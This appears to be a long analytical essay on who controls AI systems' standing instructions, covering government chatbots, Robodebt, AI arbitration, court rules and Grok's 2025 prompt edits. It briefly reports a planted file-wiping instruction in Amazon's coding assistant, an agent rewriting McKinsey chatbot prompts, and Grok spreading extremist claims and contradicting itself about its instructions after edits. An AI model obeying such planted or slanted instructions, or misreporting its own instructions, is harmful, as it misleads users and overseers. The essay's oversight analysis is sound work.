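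A deliberate edit best fits the timing on the first day. It would also explain why the refusals in different reports make much the same point in different words, since a model following a new line in its prompt would probably do that. But the model could equally have been following a line that was there from the start, because the site already said it did not offer campaign or party information. The return of the original answers on the second afternoon is weak evidence either way, since somebody may have reversed an edit or adjusted a filter that was catching too much, or there may have been no edit at all.

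Asking the question many more times would have helped show whether the refusal rate had changed. If the chatbot had refused half the time throughout, the chance of ten refusals in a row would have been only about one in a thousand. But even proof of a change would not have shown whether it came from an edit by GSA or an update by Google, or whether the aim was to protect the president or to keep the chatbot out of politics. A change log would show directly who made the change, and the reason recorded for it would be some evidence of the aim.

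### May a government limit its own chatbot to services?

There is a good case that a government may keep its chatbot from discussing political disputes. Nobody expects a passport clerk to discuss past elections, and a chatbot that sticks to forms and deadlines has fewer ways to be wrong. Its answers also carry the government's authority. If officials let it comment freely on politics, the party in power could use its reputation for neutrality to promote the party's views, which could be worse than silence. American law gives the government wide freedom to choose its own message. The Supreme Court held in *Pleasant Grove City v. Summum* (2009) that the constitution's free speech clause does not regulate the government's own speech. Voters who dislike the message can vote against the people responsible, and anyone can easily find the 2020 election result elsewhere.

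The case against rests on what the government said it was offering. The White House said in a press release that Americans could "ask any question" and get an up-to-date answer, and the site presents itself as a guide to official information. The result of a presidential election is official information, published by the National Archives. When a government chatbot declines to give the result, classing it as political commentary also implies that it is a matter of opinion. The argument that voters can punish bad choices also assumes that voters can find out who made those choices.

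Both sides could accept a limit that the government announces in advance, describes clearly enough for users to predict which questions the chatbot won't answer, and applies regardless of who benefits. Under such a rule, a chatbot would decline to say who won the 2016, 2020 and 2024 presidential elections, and would link to the official results. A limit looks more like suppression when officials introduce it after an unwelcome answer, do not announce it, and apply it to facts that their own agencies publish.

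However, equal treatment on paper is not enough. A rule against discussing any election result mostly spares one politician in practice, because few people dispute other results. The timing and the recorded reason for a rule can therefore matter more than its wording. A government could also get the same result by rewriting the pages the chatbot draws on. The chatbot's answer on climate change, for instance, cited "federal climate-science pages". Such changes are easier to detect, because archives keep dated copies of public web pages.

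By this standard, America.gov's refusals look bad but do not establish suppression. The site's published policy excludes campaign and party information, but that does not obviously cover the result of a past election, so users had no fair warning. However, the site restored the answers within about a day, and there is no public evidence that anyone intended the refusals to protect the president.

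### Britain and New York

GOV.UK Chat does a similar job, but more of how it works is documented. GDS keeps the prompts private, as GSA does, so outsiders in either country could not see a change to them. But if GOV.UK Chat stopped answering questions on some subject, a journalist would at least know which office to ask, and the logs would show when the change began.

New York City launched a chatbot for business owners in October 2023, using Microsoft's AI service. In March 2024, the news site The Markup reported that the chatbot was giving incorrect legal advice, including that landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers, that employers could take a share of workers' tips, and that shops could refuse cash. All three are illegal in New York.

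Nothing suggests that anyone intended these answers. Reporters found the errors in a few days, without special access, by asking ordinary questions and comparing the replies with published law. Mayor Eric Adams defended the chatbot as a pilot that would improve, and the city kept it online with stronger warnings. For almost two years, nobody outside the city government could make it withdraw the chatbot. In January 2026 Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, who was looking for budget savings, said he would shut it down.

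### Albania's AI "minister"

Albania's state information technology agency developed Diella, an AI assistant, with Microsoft. Diella began in January 2025 on e-Albania, the state's online services portal, where it helped people obtain official documents. In September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella as a cabinet member that would take over decisions on public tenders, in which companies bid for government contracts. He said this would make the tenders free of corruption.

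Although the AI system has the title of minister, a presidential decree made Rama himself responsible for creating and running it. The opposition called the appointment unconstitutional. Rama said tender decisions would be transferred to the system gradually, so the announcement does not show that it was choosing contractors.

Software cannot take a bribe or favour a relative, which is the argument for Diella. But someone has to write the criteria it uses to rank bids, and a person who can edit them could influence who wins without bribing an official. One line giving extra weight to "experience with similar state systems" could favour the same company in every tender. Reuters reported when Diella was announced that the government had given no details of human oversight and had not addressed the risk that someone might manipulate the system.

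Events soon showed that the risk was plausible. In December 2025, Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors had the director of the information technology agency, which built Diella to end corruption in tenders, and her deputy placed under house arrest on suspicion of rigging tenders. The arrests do not establish guilt, and the accusations concern the agency's own contracts, not Diella's output.

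### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, shows how long a faulty automated system can stay in use even when people can see what is wrong with it. The scheme used simple arithmetic and no language model. The government compared the earnings that welfare recipients had reported with their yearly income in tax records, and demanded repayment when the two did not seem to match.

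The fault was that the system averaged people's income. Welfare payments in Australia depend on income in each fortnight, but the tax records often gave only a total for a longer period, which the system divided evenly. For example, a person might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose the job, claim benefits for the other half and correctly report no income. The system would divide the yearly total of A$26,000 into 26 fortnights of A$1,000. It would then count A$1,000 a fortnight as unreported income while the person was on benefits, and calculate a debt that did not exist.

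Before Robodebt, officials usually checked such mismatches with employers. Under the scheme, recipients had to prove the figures wrong, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court, who approved a settlement in 2021, put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, raised against some 433,000 people. In 2025, the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

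Several checks could have stopped the scheme, and the 2023 report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme traced how each one failed. Lawyers in the social services department had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that calculating debts from averaged income did not fit the law. From 2017, members of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals ruled against debts based on averages. The government did not appeal, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so each ruling helped one person while the scheme continued for everyone else. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, examined the scheme in 2017, and the commission found that officials misled the investigation. The government did not concede that such debts were unlawful until November 2019, when one recipient's case reached the Federal Court.

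The commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It recommended, among other things, that agencies make the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions available for independent expert scrutiny, and that the government consider giving a new or existing body the power to monitor and audit automated decision systems.

Robodebt suggests that inspection alone would not solve the problem, since the Ombudsman already had the power to demand documents. An inspector also needs penalties for officials who mislead, the expertise to question what they hand over, and findings that bind the agency or at least become public. A language model is harder to inspect because a line in its prompt may affect only some answers, whereas anyone with a calculator could see the flaw in Robodebt's income averaging.

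### Chatbots in policy work

Ministers and officials also use chatbots to think through policy. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said in August 2025 that he often asked ChatGPT and the French chatbot Le Chat for a second opinion. Earlier that year, *New Scientist* used freedom of information law to obtain the ChatGPT records of Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary. One of his questions was why small businesses were slow to adopt AI.

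Some departments have built AI into formal procedures. The British government has a tool called Consult that sorts responses to public consultations into themes. Its first live use was on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures that drew more than 2,000 responses. The government reported that the tool's themes closely matched those officials had found by hand. In January 2026, ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Gemini.

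A slanted instruction in such a system would affect the public indirectly. If someone changed Consult's instructions so that it grouped objections about cost under "other concerns", ministers might never learn how many people had raised them. None of those people would see the summary before the decision. Officials can guard against this by sorting a random sample of responses by hand, as long as they still have the time and knowledge.

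Publication gives outsiders some chance to catch mistakes. In 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte refunded part of its fee of about A$440,000 for a report to the Australian government on automated penalties in the welfare system. The firm had used a language model, and the report cited works that do not exist and included an invented quotation from a judgment in the Robodebt litigation. A university researcher noticed because the government had put the report online and he knew the field. Outside experts normally have no chance to check advice that a chatbot gives a minister in private.

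## AI systems in dispute resolution

The two sides in a dispute want opposite outcomes, so an edit that makes an AI system stricter about evidence or deadlines will usually help one and hurt the other. Courts, online marketplaces and arbitrators use such systems. In arbitration, a private decision-maker rather than a judge settles the dispute. The decision, called an award, binds the parties, and they can seldom appeal.

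### From summary to decision

An AI system can summarise a case, propose an outcome, draft the decision or make it. In a 2025 tax case, the British tribunal judge Christopher McNall used Microsoft's Copilot to summarise documents. He disclosed this in his decision and wrote that he had checked the summaries. The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a nonprofit that administers arbitrations, offers a Resolution Simulator, which gives one party a non-binding forecast of the outcome. The AAA also has an AI arbitrator that drafts awards, which a human arbitrator reviews and signs. A US startup designed Arbitrus to decide cases without a human arbitrator.

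Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* quotes the law professor Amy Schmitz, who doubts that US courts would enforce an award if no human had signed off on it. But a signature does not show whether the human or an AI system did the reasoning behind the award.

Suppose a subcontractor claims $40,000 for extra work that a site manager ordered in conversation. The contract requires written orders, but the contractor had twice paid for spoken ones, which in many places can count as waiving the requirement. An arbitrator who reads the documents and reaches a view before comparing it with an AI draft is still judging the case. If the arbitrator relies on an AI summary that omits the two earlier payments, the subcontractor loses its best argument without anyone noticing.

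A reviewer's independence is doubtful if they rely on the system for the facts, even when it only summarises. It is more doubtful if they see a proposed outcome before forming a view, because they may then check only whether the draft is good enough to sign. A competent draft in favour of either side might pass that check.

Arbitrators disagree about how much of their work AI should do. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Beyond the Courtroom* reports that in a 2025 survey by the law firm White & Case, 77% of respondents were comfortable with AI-assisted calculation of damages, costs and interest, and 66% supported using AI to summarise submissions. The Chartered Institute of Arbitrators' guideline, quoted in Arbitration Matters' *Québec*, advises arbitrators against delegating legal analysis, or the application of law to facts, to AI tools if this could influence the decision. The AAA's system does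 both if the parties agree.

### How the AAA's AI arbitrator works

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) opened its AI arbitrator to documents-only construction cases on 3 November 2025, according to its announcement, *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). The AAA's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* describes the procedure, and two law firms have added details.

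1. The case must be a construction dispute between two parties that needs no live witnesses. Only low-value claims qualify, according to Akin's *International Arbitration*. Both sides must agree to use the system, or the case goes to an ordinary AAA arbitration.
2. The parties upload their claims and evidence to the AAA's case management platform.
3. The system extracts the factual and legal arguments for each claim and summarises them. Each side checks that the summary of its own case is right.
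4. The system analyses the evidence, applies the law and drafts an award with references to the documents. The parties never see this draft.
5. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, revises it if necessary and issues the final award. The AAA selects this person and trains them for AI-led cases, according to the law firm Gowling WLG.

Akin reported that the AAA planned to add other industries and larger claims during 2026, but the AAA's *AI Arbitration Explained* still lists only two-party construction cases decided on documents. The AAA says the system saves 20–25% of the time and at least 35% of the cost. These figures came from early testing and were first published three weeks before the launch, so they do not describe real cases. The association's June 2026 statement, *The AAA® AI Arbitrator*, gives no number of cases, so it is hard to tell whether anyone depends on the system yet.

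The American Arbitration Association (AAA), as the deployer, sets the system's standing instructions. It trained the system on its own past construction awards and had experts refine the results. An internal AI Governance Committee oversees compliance, ethics and the system's outputs. An article listed on the AAA's *AI Arbitrator* page suggests that the consulting firm McKinsey also helped. Neither the list of questions and answers nor the June statement names the provider of the underlying model, includes the system prompt or commits the AAA to telling parties about changes to it.

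The AAA writes that its system is "not a black box", because the parties can check the summaries. Checking them protects the parties from having their case misunderstood. But the subcontractor could approve a perfect summary and still lose because of an instruction it has no opportunity to see, which tells the system to apply written-order clauses strictly.

A party could run several versions of its argument through the Resolution Simulator before filing and keep the one that does best. If the simulator and the AI arbitrator share a model or instructions, that party has in effect tested its argument on the arbitrator in advance. The June statement stresses that the two tools have different purposes but does not address this possibility.

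### How far reviewers defer to a draft

The AAA's main safeguard is to make the human arbitrator responsible for catching any mistake in the draft. How well this works depends on how often arbitrators disagree with drafts, but the AAA's explanations include no figure for this.

Evidence from other kinds of work suggests that good drafts can make people careless. In Fabrizio Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), 181 recruiters judged job applications with the help of AI. Those who had the better AI put in less effort and were less accurate than those who had a weaker one. A draft can also change what its reader thinks. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked people to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. People whose writing assistant the team had secretly set to favour one side wrote more in favour of that side, and also moved towards it in a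 survey afterwards.

Judges do not always follow computer-generated risk reports. In Dane County, Wisconsin, Kosuke Imai and colleagues (2023) arranged for the court to receive these reports in only some bail cases, chosen at random. The reports made little difference to the decisions.

A risk report is easier to ignore than a draft award, because an arbitrator can disregard a score instantly but has to rewrite a twenty-page draft they disagree with. The expected savings probably come largely from the arbitrator's hours, so an arbitrator who reread the whole file before looking at the draft would lose much of the saving.

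The American Arbitration Association's *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (2026) reports, from a survey of arbitration professionals, that those who often use these tools trust them more. They may have learned from good results, or those who already trusted AI may use it more. A better test would be to plant errors in practice drafts and count how many the arbitrators catch. The AAA already trains its reviewers, so it could run this test cheaply.

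### Courts and online platforms

Courts use AI mostly for routine work. A higher court in Stuttgart uses an assistant called OLGA to sort similar lawsuits over diesel emissions, and a local court in Frankfurt tested a program that suggests standard passages for judgments about delayed flights. Brazil's Supreme Federal Court introduced a language model in December 2024 to draft summaries and case reports. More such systems are likely. In September 2026 the AI company Clio hired the chief executive of the American Arbitration Association (AAA), a former chief justice of Michigan, to run its judiciary business (Law360, *AAA President Joining Clio To Lead Courts Expansion*).

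Sorting claims can do harm even though it decides nothing. If a system groups an unusual claim with standard ones, a judge with standard passages at hand may never notice what was unusual about it.

Some judges have signed AI-written text without checking it. In October 2025 two US federal judges, Julien Neals and Henry Wingate, acknowledged that their staff had used AI to prepare orders containing serious errors. Both had withdrawn the orders after lawyers pointed out the errors. Chambers and Partners' *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts* describes a case in which an Indian trial court relied on precedents that AI had invented. In July 2026 India's Supreme Court criticised two company-law tribunals for the same failing, according to the Kluwer Arbitration Blog.

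Online marketplaces have long let software decide disputes. Colin Rule, who used to run eBay's dispute system, says it handled about 60 million disputes a year, roughly 90% of them without staff. The system first helped the buyer and seller negotiate, then applied eBay's rules if they could not agree. For a dispute over a $30 parcel, this is probably better than going to court, which would cost more than the parcel. But eBay writes the rules and earns fees from sales, so it has its own interest in whether buyers or sellers win.

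### Experiments with AI as the judge

Eric Posner and Shivam Saran tested a language model as a judge in *Judge AI* (2025). They repeated an experiment in which 31 US federal judges had decided an invented appeal in a war crimes case. The researchers varied whether the defendant seemed sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision fitted precedent. Sympathy had influenced the judges, but precedent had no noticeable effect on them. OpenAI's GPT-4o followed precedent and was not noticeably influenced by sympathy, as was true of law students in an earlier version of the experiment. Posner and Saran tried several prompts to make the model behave more like the judges, but none worked.

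In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), the same two researchers asked GPT-5 which state's law applied to an accident. The model followed the law every time, compared with about half the time for 61 federal judges.

Neither result shows whether the model or a human is the better judge. A litigant with a strong legal case might prefer the model, while one who needs a judge to see that a rule would work unfairly might prefer a person. The failed prompts show that edit authority, the practical ability to change standing instructions, does not give control over everything about how a model decides. Someone who wanted a merciful AI judge might have to retrain the model or choose another.

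On less clear questions, small changes of wording can change a model's answer. In *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025), Jonathan Choi found that models' interpretations of legal texts depended heavily on how he phrased the question. Abhishek Purushothama and colleagues found in *Not Ready for the Bench* (2025) that changing only the format of a question could reverse a model's conclusion. Andrew Blair-Stanek and Benjamin Van Durme (2025) asked models the same hard question several times in identical wording and got different answers about which side should win.

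Newer models may be more consistent than the ones in these tests. The researchers also changed wording that should not have affected the outcome, whereas someone who wanted to favour contractors would choose wording that affects it. Such an edit would have the most effect in close cases, where a reviewer would also find it hardest to call the result wrong.

### The secret risk score in *State v. Loomis*

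Courts had to rule on software with secret methods well before language models existed. In 2013 prosecutors in Wisconsin charged Eric Loomis over a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part in it but pleaded guilty to fleeing the police and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report for his sentencing included scores from COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely someone is to reoffend. The scores indicated a high risk, and the judge mentioned them when sentencing him to six years in prison. Northpointe, the company that owned COMPAS, treated its method as a trade secret, so neither Loomis nor the judge could examine it.

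The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence in 2016. It reasoned that Loomis could check the information that went into the scores, which came from his own answers and public records, and that the judge had enough other reasons for the sentence. It also barred judges from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it required reports to warn them that the method is secret and that some studies had found signs of racial bias. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

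Checking a program's inputs does not show how much weight each one carries. If COMPAS had counted a late school assignment as heavily as a burglary, Loomis could have confirmed that both entries were accurate without discovering that they were weighted equally. Similarly, parties who approve the AI arbitrator's summaries can't see how much weight it gives each point. A judge who reads the warning that a score may be biased still doesn't know whether to adjust the score up or down, or by how much.

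### The award that a Quebec court set aside

Ten years later, a Quebec Superior Court judge was less forgiving in *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026). A care provider called Osman wanted about C$1.2 million in back payments from a public health authority. Their agreement allowed 90 days to give notice of a disagreement, but Osman's association gave notice almost three years after the authority's final refusal. In August 2025 the arbitrator dismissed the claim as too late.

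The arbitrator's award cited an article, three court decisions and an earlier arbitration award to support its legal reasoning. Nobody could find the article, and the other four sources did not exist. On 22 April 2026 Justice Martin Sheehan set the award aside and told the parties to choose a new arbitrator.

Quebec courts may set aside an award only on a few grounds, and legal error is not one of them. The judge, Sheehan, rejected the argument that the 90-day limit was unlawful and relied instead on a rule that arbitrators must follow the procedure the parties agreed on.

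Sheehan reasoned that parties who choose an arbitrator are entitled to a decision by that person. Writing out the reasons is part of deciding, he argued, because a judge often discovers only while writing that a first impression was wrong. An arbitrator also has to keep deliberations secret, so that the award reflects nobody else's opinion. He therefore concluded that arbitrators may not delegate their decisions, but may use research assistants, translators and AI tools as long as they remain responsible for the reasoning.

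The health authority argued that nobody had proved any use of AI. Sheehan replied that a civil case requires proof only on the balance of probabilities. Since every legal authority cited in support of the arbitrator's own reasoning was fictitious, Sheehan found that the arbitrator had delegated the decision and failed to check the result. He added that a minor use of AI, or a false citation on a side issue, might not justify the same outcome.

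The false citations prove that the arbitrator did not check them, but not that he delegated the decision to a chatbot. He could have decided that the claim was late, an unsurprising conclusion after three years, and then asked the chatbot for supporting cases. Still, the losing side could not know whether he had done so, and Sheehan thought a proper check might have changed the arbitrator's mind.

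Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* says this is apparently the first time a state court has set aside an AI-drafted award, and notes that similar rules apply in many other countries. In an earlier American case, *LaPaglia v. Valve*, a man tried to have an award set aside, alleging that the arbitrator had used AI to write it, but the court dismissed his petition for lack of jurisdiction, according to Mondaq's *From Algorithms to Awards*.

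The Quebec parties caught the problem because the draft cited sources that did not exist. Simson (2026), in *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions*, asks how anyone could tell that an arbitrator had relied too much on AI if the award contained no such obvious mistakes. With real citations, the Quebec award would probably have stood, even if the arbitrator had signed it without reading it.

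### India's draft court rules

India's judges are trying to settle these matters in advance. In June 2026 an official committee published a draft of the Supreme Court of India's *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Courts, 2026* (2026) for comment. The draft covers every court, as well as tribunals and commissions that decide cases. A lawyers' association urged caution in July, according to LiveLaw's *SCAORA Submits Recommendations On Supreme Court's Draft AI Regulations, Raises Concerns* (2026). The rules were still a draft in late November.

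The draft allows AI for scheduling, transcription, translation, legal research and chatbots that explain procedure, once the court's authorities have approved each use. It would ban risk scores, including for bail and for the credibility of witnesses, so an Indian court could not use one as the court in *Loomis* did. Judges could not base a decision solely on AI output. The draft also presumes in favour of adopting AI, and courts would have to record their reasons for refusing a tool.

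Two of the draft's provisions are weaker than they look. Officers must take reasonable care to verify AI output, but may skip this if they record why. The draft bans unexplainable systems wherever they could materially affect someone's rights. It counts a system as explainable if it can give a layperson an understandable account of its reasoning, but a language model can write such an account for almost any answer, whether or not the account matches how it produced the answer. Read literally, the definition could allow the systems that the ban seems meant to exclude.

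Under the draft regulations, each court would keep a register of its AI systems, with their suppliers, purposes, audits and incidents. The register would not have to record changes to a system's instructions. Courts would audit the systems only in-house, at least once a year, and could not share source code, algorithms or datasets with outsiders, according to DSCI's *Brief on Draft Regulations for Use of AI in Courts, 2026*. Private suppliers would have to let the court's own AI staff inspect their systems. Anyone harmed by a prohibited use could apply to the court for a remedy.

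One reason to keep auditors out is that the government is the largest litigant in Indian courts, and letting its officials inspect the judges' software would give one party a view of the judges' work. But under the draft, the court would choose the system, approve it, audit it and hear complaints about it. A litigant who suspected the system had biased instructions would need evidence that only the court holds.

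### Whether a hearing can be fair if one side controls the instructions

A stronger objection than secrecy is that a party cannot have a fair hearing if the other party, or a body the other party pays, can edit the decision-maker's instructions. If the contractor in the $40,000 dispute had this power, it could add "apply written-order clauses unless the documents clearly show that the parties gave them up". This instruction sounds sensible and names nobody, but it favours contractors over subcontractors who took spoken orders.

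A party has good reason to object when its opponent can edit the instructions of the AI system deciding their dispute. Under an old principle, nobody may judge their own case, even without proof of cheating. In *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927), the US Supreme Court reversed a conviction because the mayor who tried the case received extra pay only if he convicted. An online marketplace is in a similar position when its software rules on a seller's appeal against a suspension the marketplace imposed. The seller needs someone independent who can decide the matter afresh.

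The objection is weaker when a party pays the body in question. Both sides usually pay an arbitration institution, and subcontractors would soon stop agreeing to use one known to favour contractors. Institutions also shaped outcomes long before AI, by writing procedural rules and keeping lists of arbitrators. The Quebec parties, for example, had to choose from a list of ten arbitrators.

The incentives change when one side brings hundreds of cases and the other only one. In 2009 Minnesota's attorney general sued the National Arbitration Forum, which handled large numbers of consumer debt cases, alleging that it had hidden its ties to the debt collection industry. Within days the Forum agreed to stop taking consumer disputes. Nothing suggests that the AAA's system favours anyone, and two construction companies are more evenly matched than a bank and a cardholder. But the AAA writes the instructions,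 trains the reviewers and assigns one to each case, so the parties have to trust it at every stage.

The parties' consent is a good defence of the AAA's system, since either side can insist on an ordinary arbitration, but a weak defence of a marketplace's system, since users must accept its dispute rules to trade there. Even parties who agree willingly do so based on their understanding of the system at the time, and its instructions may change before the award. Since the Quebec ruling rested on the parties' right to the arbitrator they chose, Arbitration Matters concludes that parties who expressly agree to an AI decision would have very little room to challenge it.

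The right to appeal gives some protection to parties who lose unfairly in court, but arbitration usually allows no appeal on the merits, and even a court of appeal sees one case at a time. A system might draft 1,000 awards in disputes between contractors and subcontractors, 200 of them close. If a new instruction tipped one in ten of the close cases towards the contractor, 20 subcontractors would lose who would otherwise have won. Each award would cite real documents and apply a defensible reading of the law, so an appeal judge who read any one of them would find nothing to correct.

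Human arbitrators hide their reasoning too. Sympathy influenced the judges in the war crimes experiment, and few judges would admit that in a judgment. A person's prejudices may be worse than anything in a system prompt. But arbitrators have different prejudices, which partly cancel out across many cases, and a party can look into an arbitrator's past and object to a conflict of interest. A slanted instruction biases every case the system handles in the same way, and whoever controls it can rewrite it overnight, which no outsider can do to an arbitrator's opinions.

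Another reason to allow inspection is that an AI system can be retested on the same case, whereas a human arbitrator cannot forget a case and decide it again without a particular prejudice. The system's operator can run the same hundred files under the old and new instructions, several times each to allow for chance, and count how many outcomes change. The AAA could do this before every edit and give the parties the result.

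## Who can change an AI system's standing instructions

Edit authority is the practical ability to change an AI system's standing instructions, with or without permission. An engineer who can change a prompt alone has this authority even if company policy requires a colleague's approval, while the colleague may lack it if the software only lets them approve edits. An arbitration body that retests its AI system before every edit is therefore protected only against edits it knows about.

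For any system, it helps to ask separately who can change its instructions, who has permission to, and who would learn of the change. The answers typically differ a good deal depending on who wants to make the change.

| | Able to make a change? | Permission? | Who would learn of it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single engineer | Yes, if the software accepts an edit from one person | Usually only with a colleague's approval | Colleagues who read the record of edits, and users if answers turn strange |
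| The company's leadership | Yes, by giving an order | Yes, within the law and the company's contracts | The staff who carry out the order |
| A deployer using another company's model | Yes, for its own prompt, filters and stored answers | Yes, within the provider's terms | Its own staff, and perhaps the provider |
| A contractor | Yes, if it built or maintains the system | Only for work the contract covers | The deployer, if it sees the contractor's edits |
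| An intruder | Yes, after breaking in | No | Possibly nobody until something goes wrong |

Contractors can also change a system's instructions, though they are easy to overlook. Suppose the agency that pays the heating allowance hires a firm to run its chatbot, and one of the firm's engineers adds a line telling it to keep answers short to save money. The contract requires the firm to keep costs down, so the engineer may well have permission. The chatbot then stops telling claimants about exceptions, and the agency finds out only if the firm has to send it every edit.

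A deployer may not know all the instructions in its own system. In August 2025 the software developer Simon Willison asked OpenAI's GPT-5 for the date through the developer interface, and it answered correctly. A model cannot learn today's date from training, so OpenAI was apparently adding its own text to whatever a developer wrote. Another user got the model to repeat what seemed to be this text, which also set a low default level of detail. Developers could override that default, but an agency unaware of it might never think to do so.

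In a test on 28 February 2026, an AI agent from the security company CodeWall broke into the consulting firm McKinsey's internal chatbot, Lilli, in under two hours and without a password. Wharton's *Two Early 2026 AI Exposures* (2026) reports that the agent could rewrite 95 system prompts, which shape the answers that tens of thousands of consultants get. A hostile intruder with the same access could have slanted the firm's advice without changing the chatbot's code.

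In July 2025, someone planted an instruction in Amazon's programming assistant that told it to delete the user's files and online storage. According to SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025), the intruder submitted a change to the tool's public code on 13 July and claimed to have then received administrator access. The instruction went out in the official release of 17 July. The risk of real damage appears to have been low, as 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer Wiping Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent* noted.

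### Grok in 2025

The best-documented edits are to Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, because xAI publicly admitted to several bad ones. xAI is both provider and deployer. Grok holds private chats and also replies in public to people who mention its account on X, the social network that Musk also owns.

In February 2025, within a week of Grok 3's release, users found an instruction in its system prompt to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". xAI did not hide the prompt, so users could ask Grok for it. Nolan (2025) reported in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee* that Igor Babuschkin, an xAI cofounder, blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI and had changed the prompt without asking anyone. Babuschkin said that Musk was not involved. The only remedy was to remove the instruction, which he said xAI did as soon as people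 pointed it out. He thought the system was working as it should because xAI kept its prompts open.

The next, much more conspicuous edit came at about 3:15 am Pacific time on 14 May, when someone changed the prompt for Grok's account on X. Grok began to raise claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about a baseball player's salary or a streaming service's name. Users posted examples, and CNBC reproduced the behaviour. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that the replies stopped within a few hours and that someone deleted many of them.

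xAI took more than a day to explain. It then blamed an "unauthorized modification" by someone who had got round its review process, but named nobody. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* lists what xAI promised: to publish its system prompts on GitHub, a site where developers share code, to stop employees from editing them without review, and to have a team watch Grok's answers around the clock.

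Grok gave conflicting answers about whether someone had programmed it to promote the claim, telling CNBC that nobody had and the social scientist Zeynep Tufekci that somebody had. According to *Grok’s Fixation on South Africa*, xAI also blamed the May edit for a later answer in which Grok doubted that the Nazis killed six million Jews. Because xAI did not disclose the edit's wording, outsiders could not judge whether it would have had both effects.

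In July 2025 xAI deliberately changed Grok's politics by editing its prompt. Lucas Hansen of CivAI, a nonprofit that explains AI to the public, dated the edit to 7 July in Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (2025). xAI told Grok in the new prompt to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to avoid politically incorrect claims that it could support. Users soon complained that Grok's answers had moved to the right. Grok reportedly told one user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental". Musk had previously complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media", but it was unclear whether he had ordered the edit.

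A separate change went live at about 11 pm Pacific time that Monday. The next day Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", and xAI suspended its replies 16 hours after the change. At the end of the week xAI apologised and said an update to other code had accidentally brought back old instructions, according to its statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). xAI said its engineers had run experiments to find the lines responsible and blamed three. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", and another instructed it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, so it matched the tone of extremist posts. xAI removed the old code, reworked the system and said it would publish the new prompt.

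xAI did not treat the line on media bias as a mistake. The prompt still told Grok to assume bias in the media after the repair, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior*.

The prompt only partly explains the antisemitic posts. Ian Bicking, whom Willison quoted, argued that a small prompt change could not make other companies' models espouse Nazism, so xAI must have been less careful about safety in general.

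Grok could favour its owner's views even without an instruction to do so. When users asked the new Grok 4 for its opinion on a controversial subject, they noticed that it sometimes searched X for Musk's posts. xAI said the model reasoned that it had no opinions of its own and that xAI had made it, so it looked up what the company or Musk had said. On 15 July xAI announced a new line in the prompt telling Grok to rely on independent analysis instead.

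xAI's story of a lone employee is plausible for February and May, since both edits were clumsy and embarrassed the company. Musk often repeats claims about violence against white South Africans, which is a reason for suspicion but no evidence that he ordered anything. Only xAI has the records that could settle it. If a senior person had asked for the edits, the public might have heard the same story.

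### Whether xAI kept publishing its prompts

xAI did begin to publish its prompts. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) listed prompts for Grok 3, Grok 4 and the account on X, along with text that xAI inserts when other developers use its models.

xAI's published collection of prompts was incomplete from early on. Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the line about offending the politically correct was missing from the published history. xAI was copying prompts to the site by hand, and he urged the company to automate the process.

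It is also out of date. In September 2026 xAI's GitHub page still listed the last update to the prompts as 18 November 2025, although the company had updated several other projects there in August and September. xAI probably stopped keeping its promise about six months after making it. The prompts could have stayed the same for almost ten months, but that is hard to believe because the company made several edits in one week of July 2025.

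In July 2026 xAI also released the code of its programming tool, Grok Build, including its system prompt, after users discovered that the tool could upload whole folders of their files to the company's storage.

### What the four companies publish

In April 2026, Willison wrote in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (2026) that Anthropic was the only major AI company to publish the system prompts for its chat products. Its archive goes back to July 2024, so he could compare versions when a new model came out in September. He reported in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics* (2026) that a long passage forbidding Claude to reproduce lyrics had appeared within days of news that two music publishers were suing Anthropic, and he doubted that this was a coincidence. The archive provides dated texts but, unlike a change log, doesn't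 record why Anthropic made an edit or who approved it.

Anthropic's published prompts do not include those for its programming tool, Claude Code, and its office assistant, Cowork. They also omit text that Anthropic adds for particular features. When Willison asked the new model about ending abusive conversations, its answer described rules that were not in the published prompt and attributed them to one of these additions. A model can be wrong about its own instructions, but Anthropic calls the published texts the "core system prompts", which is consistent with there being other instructions.

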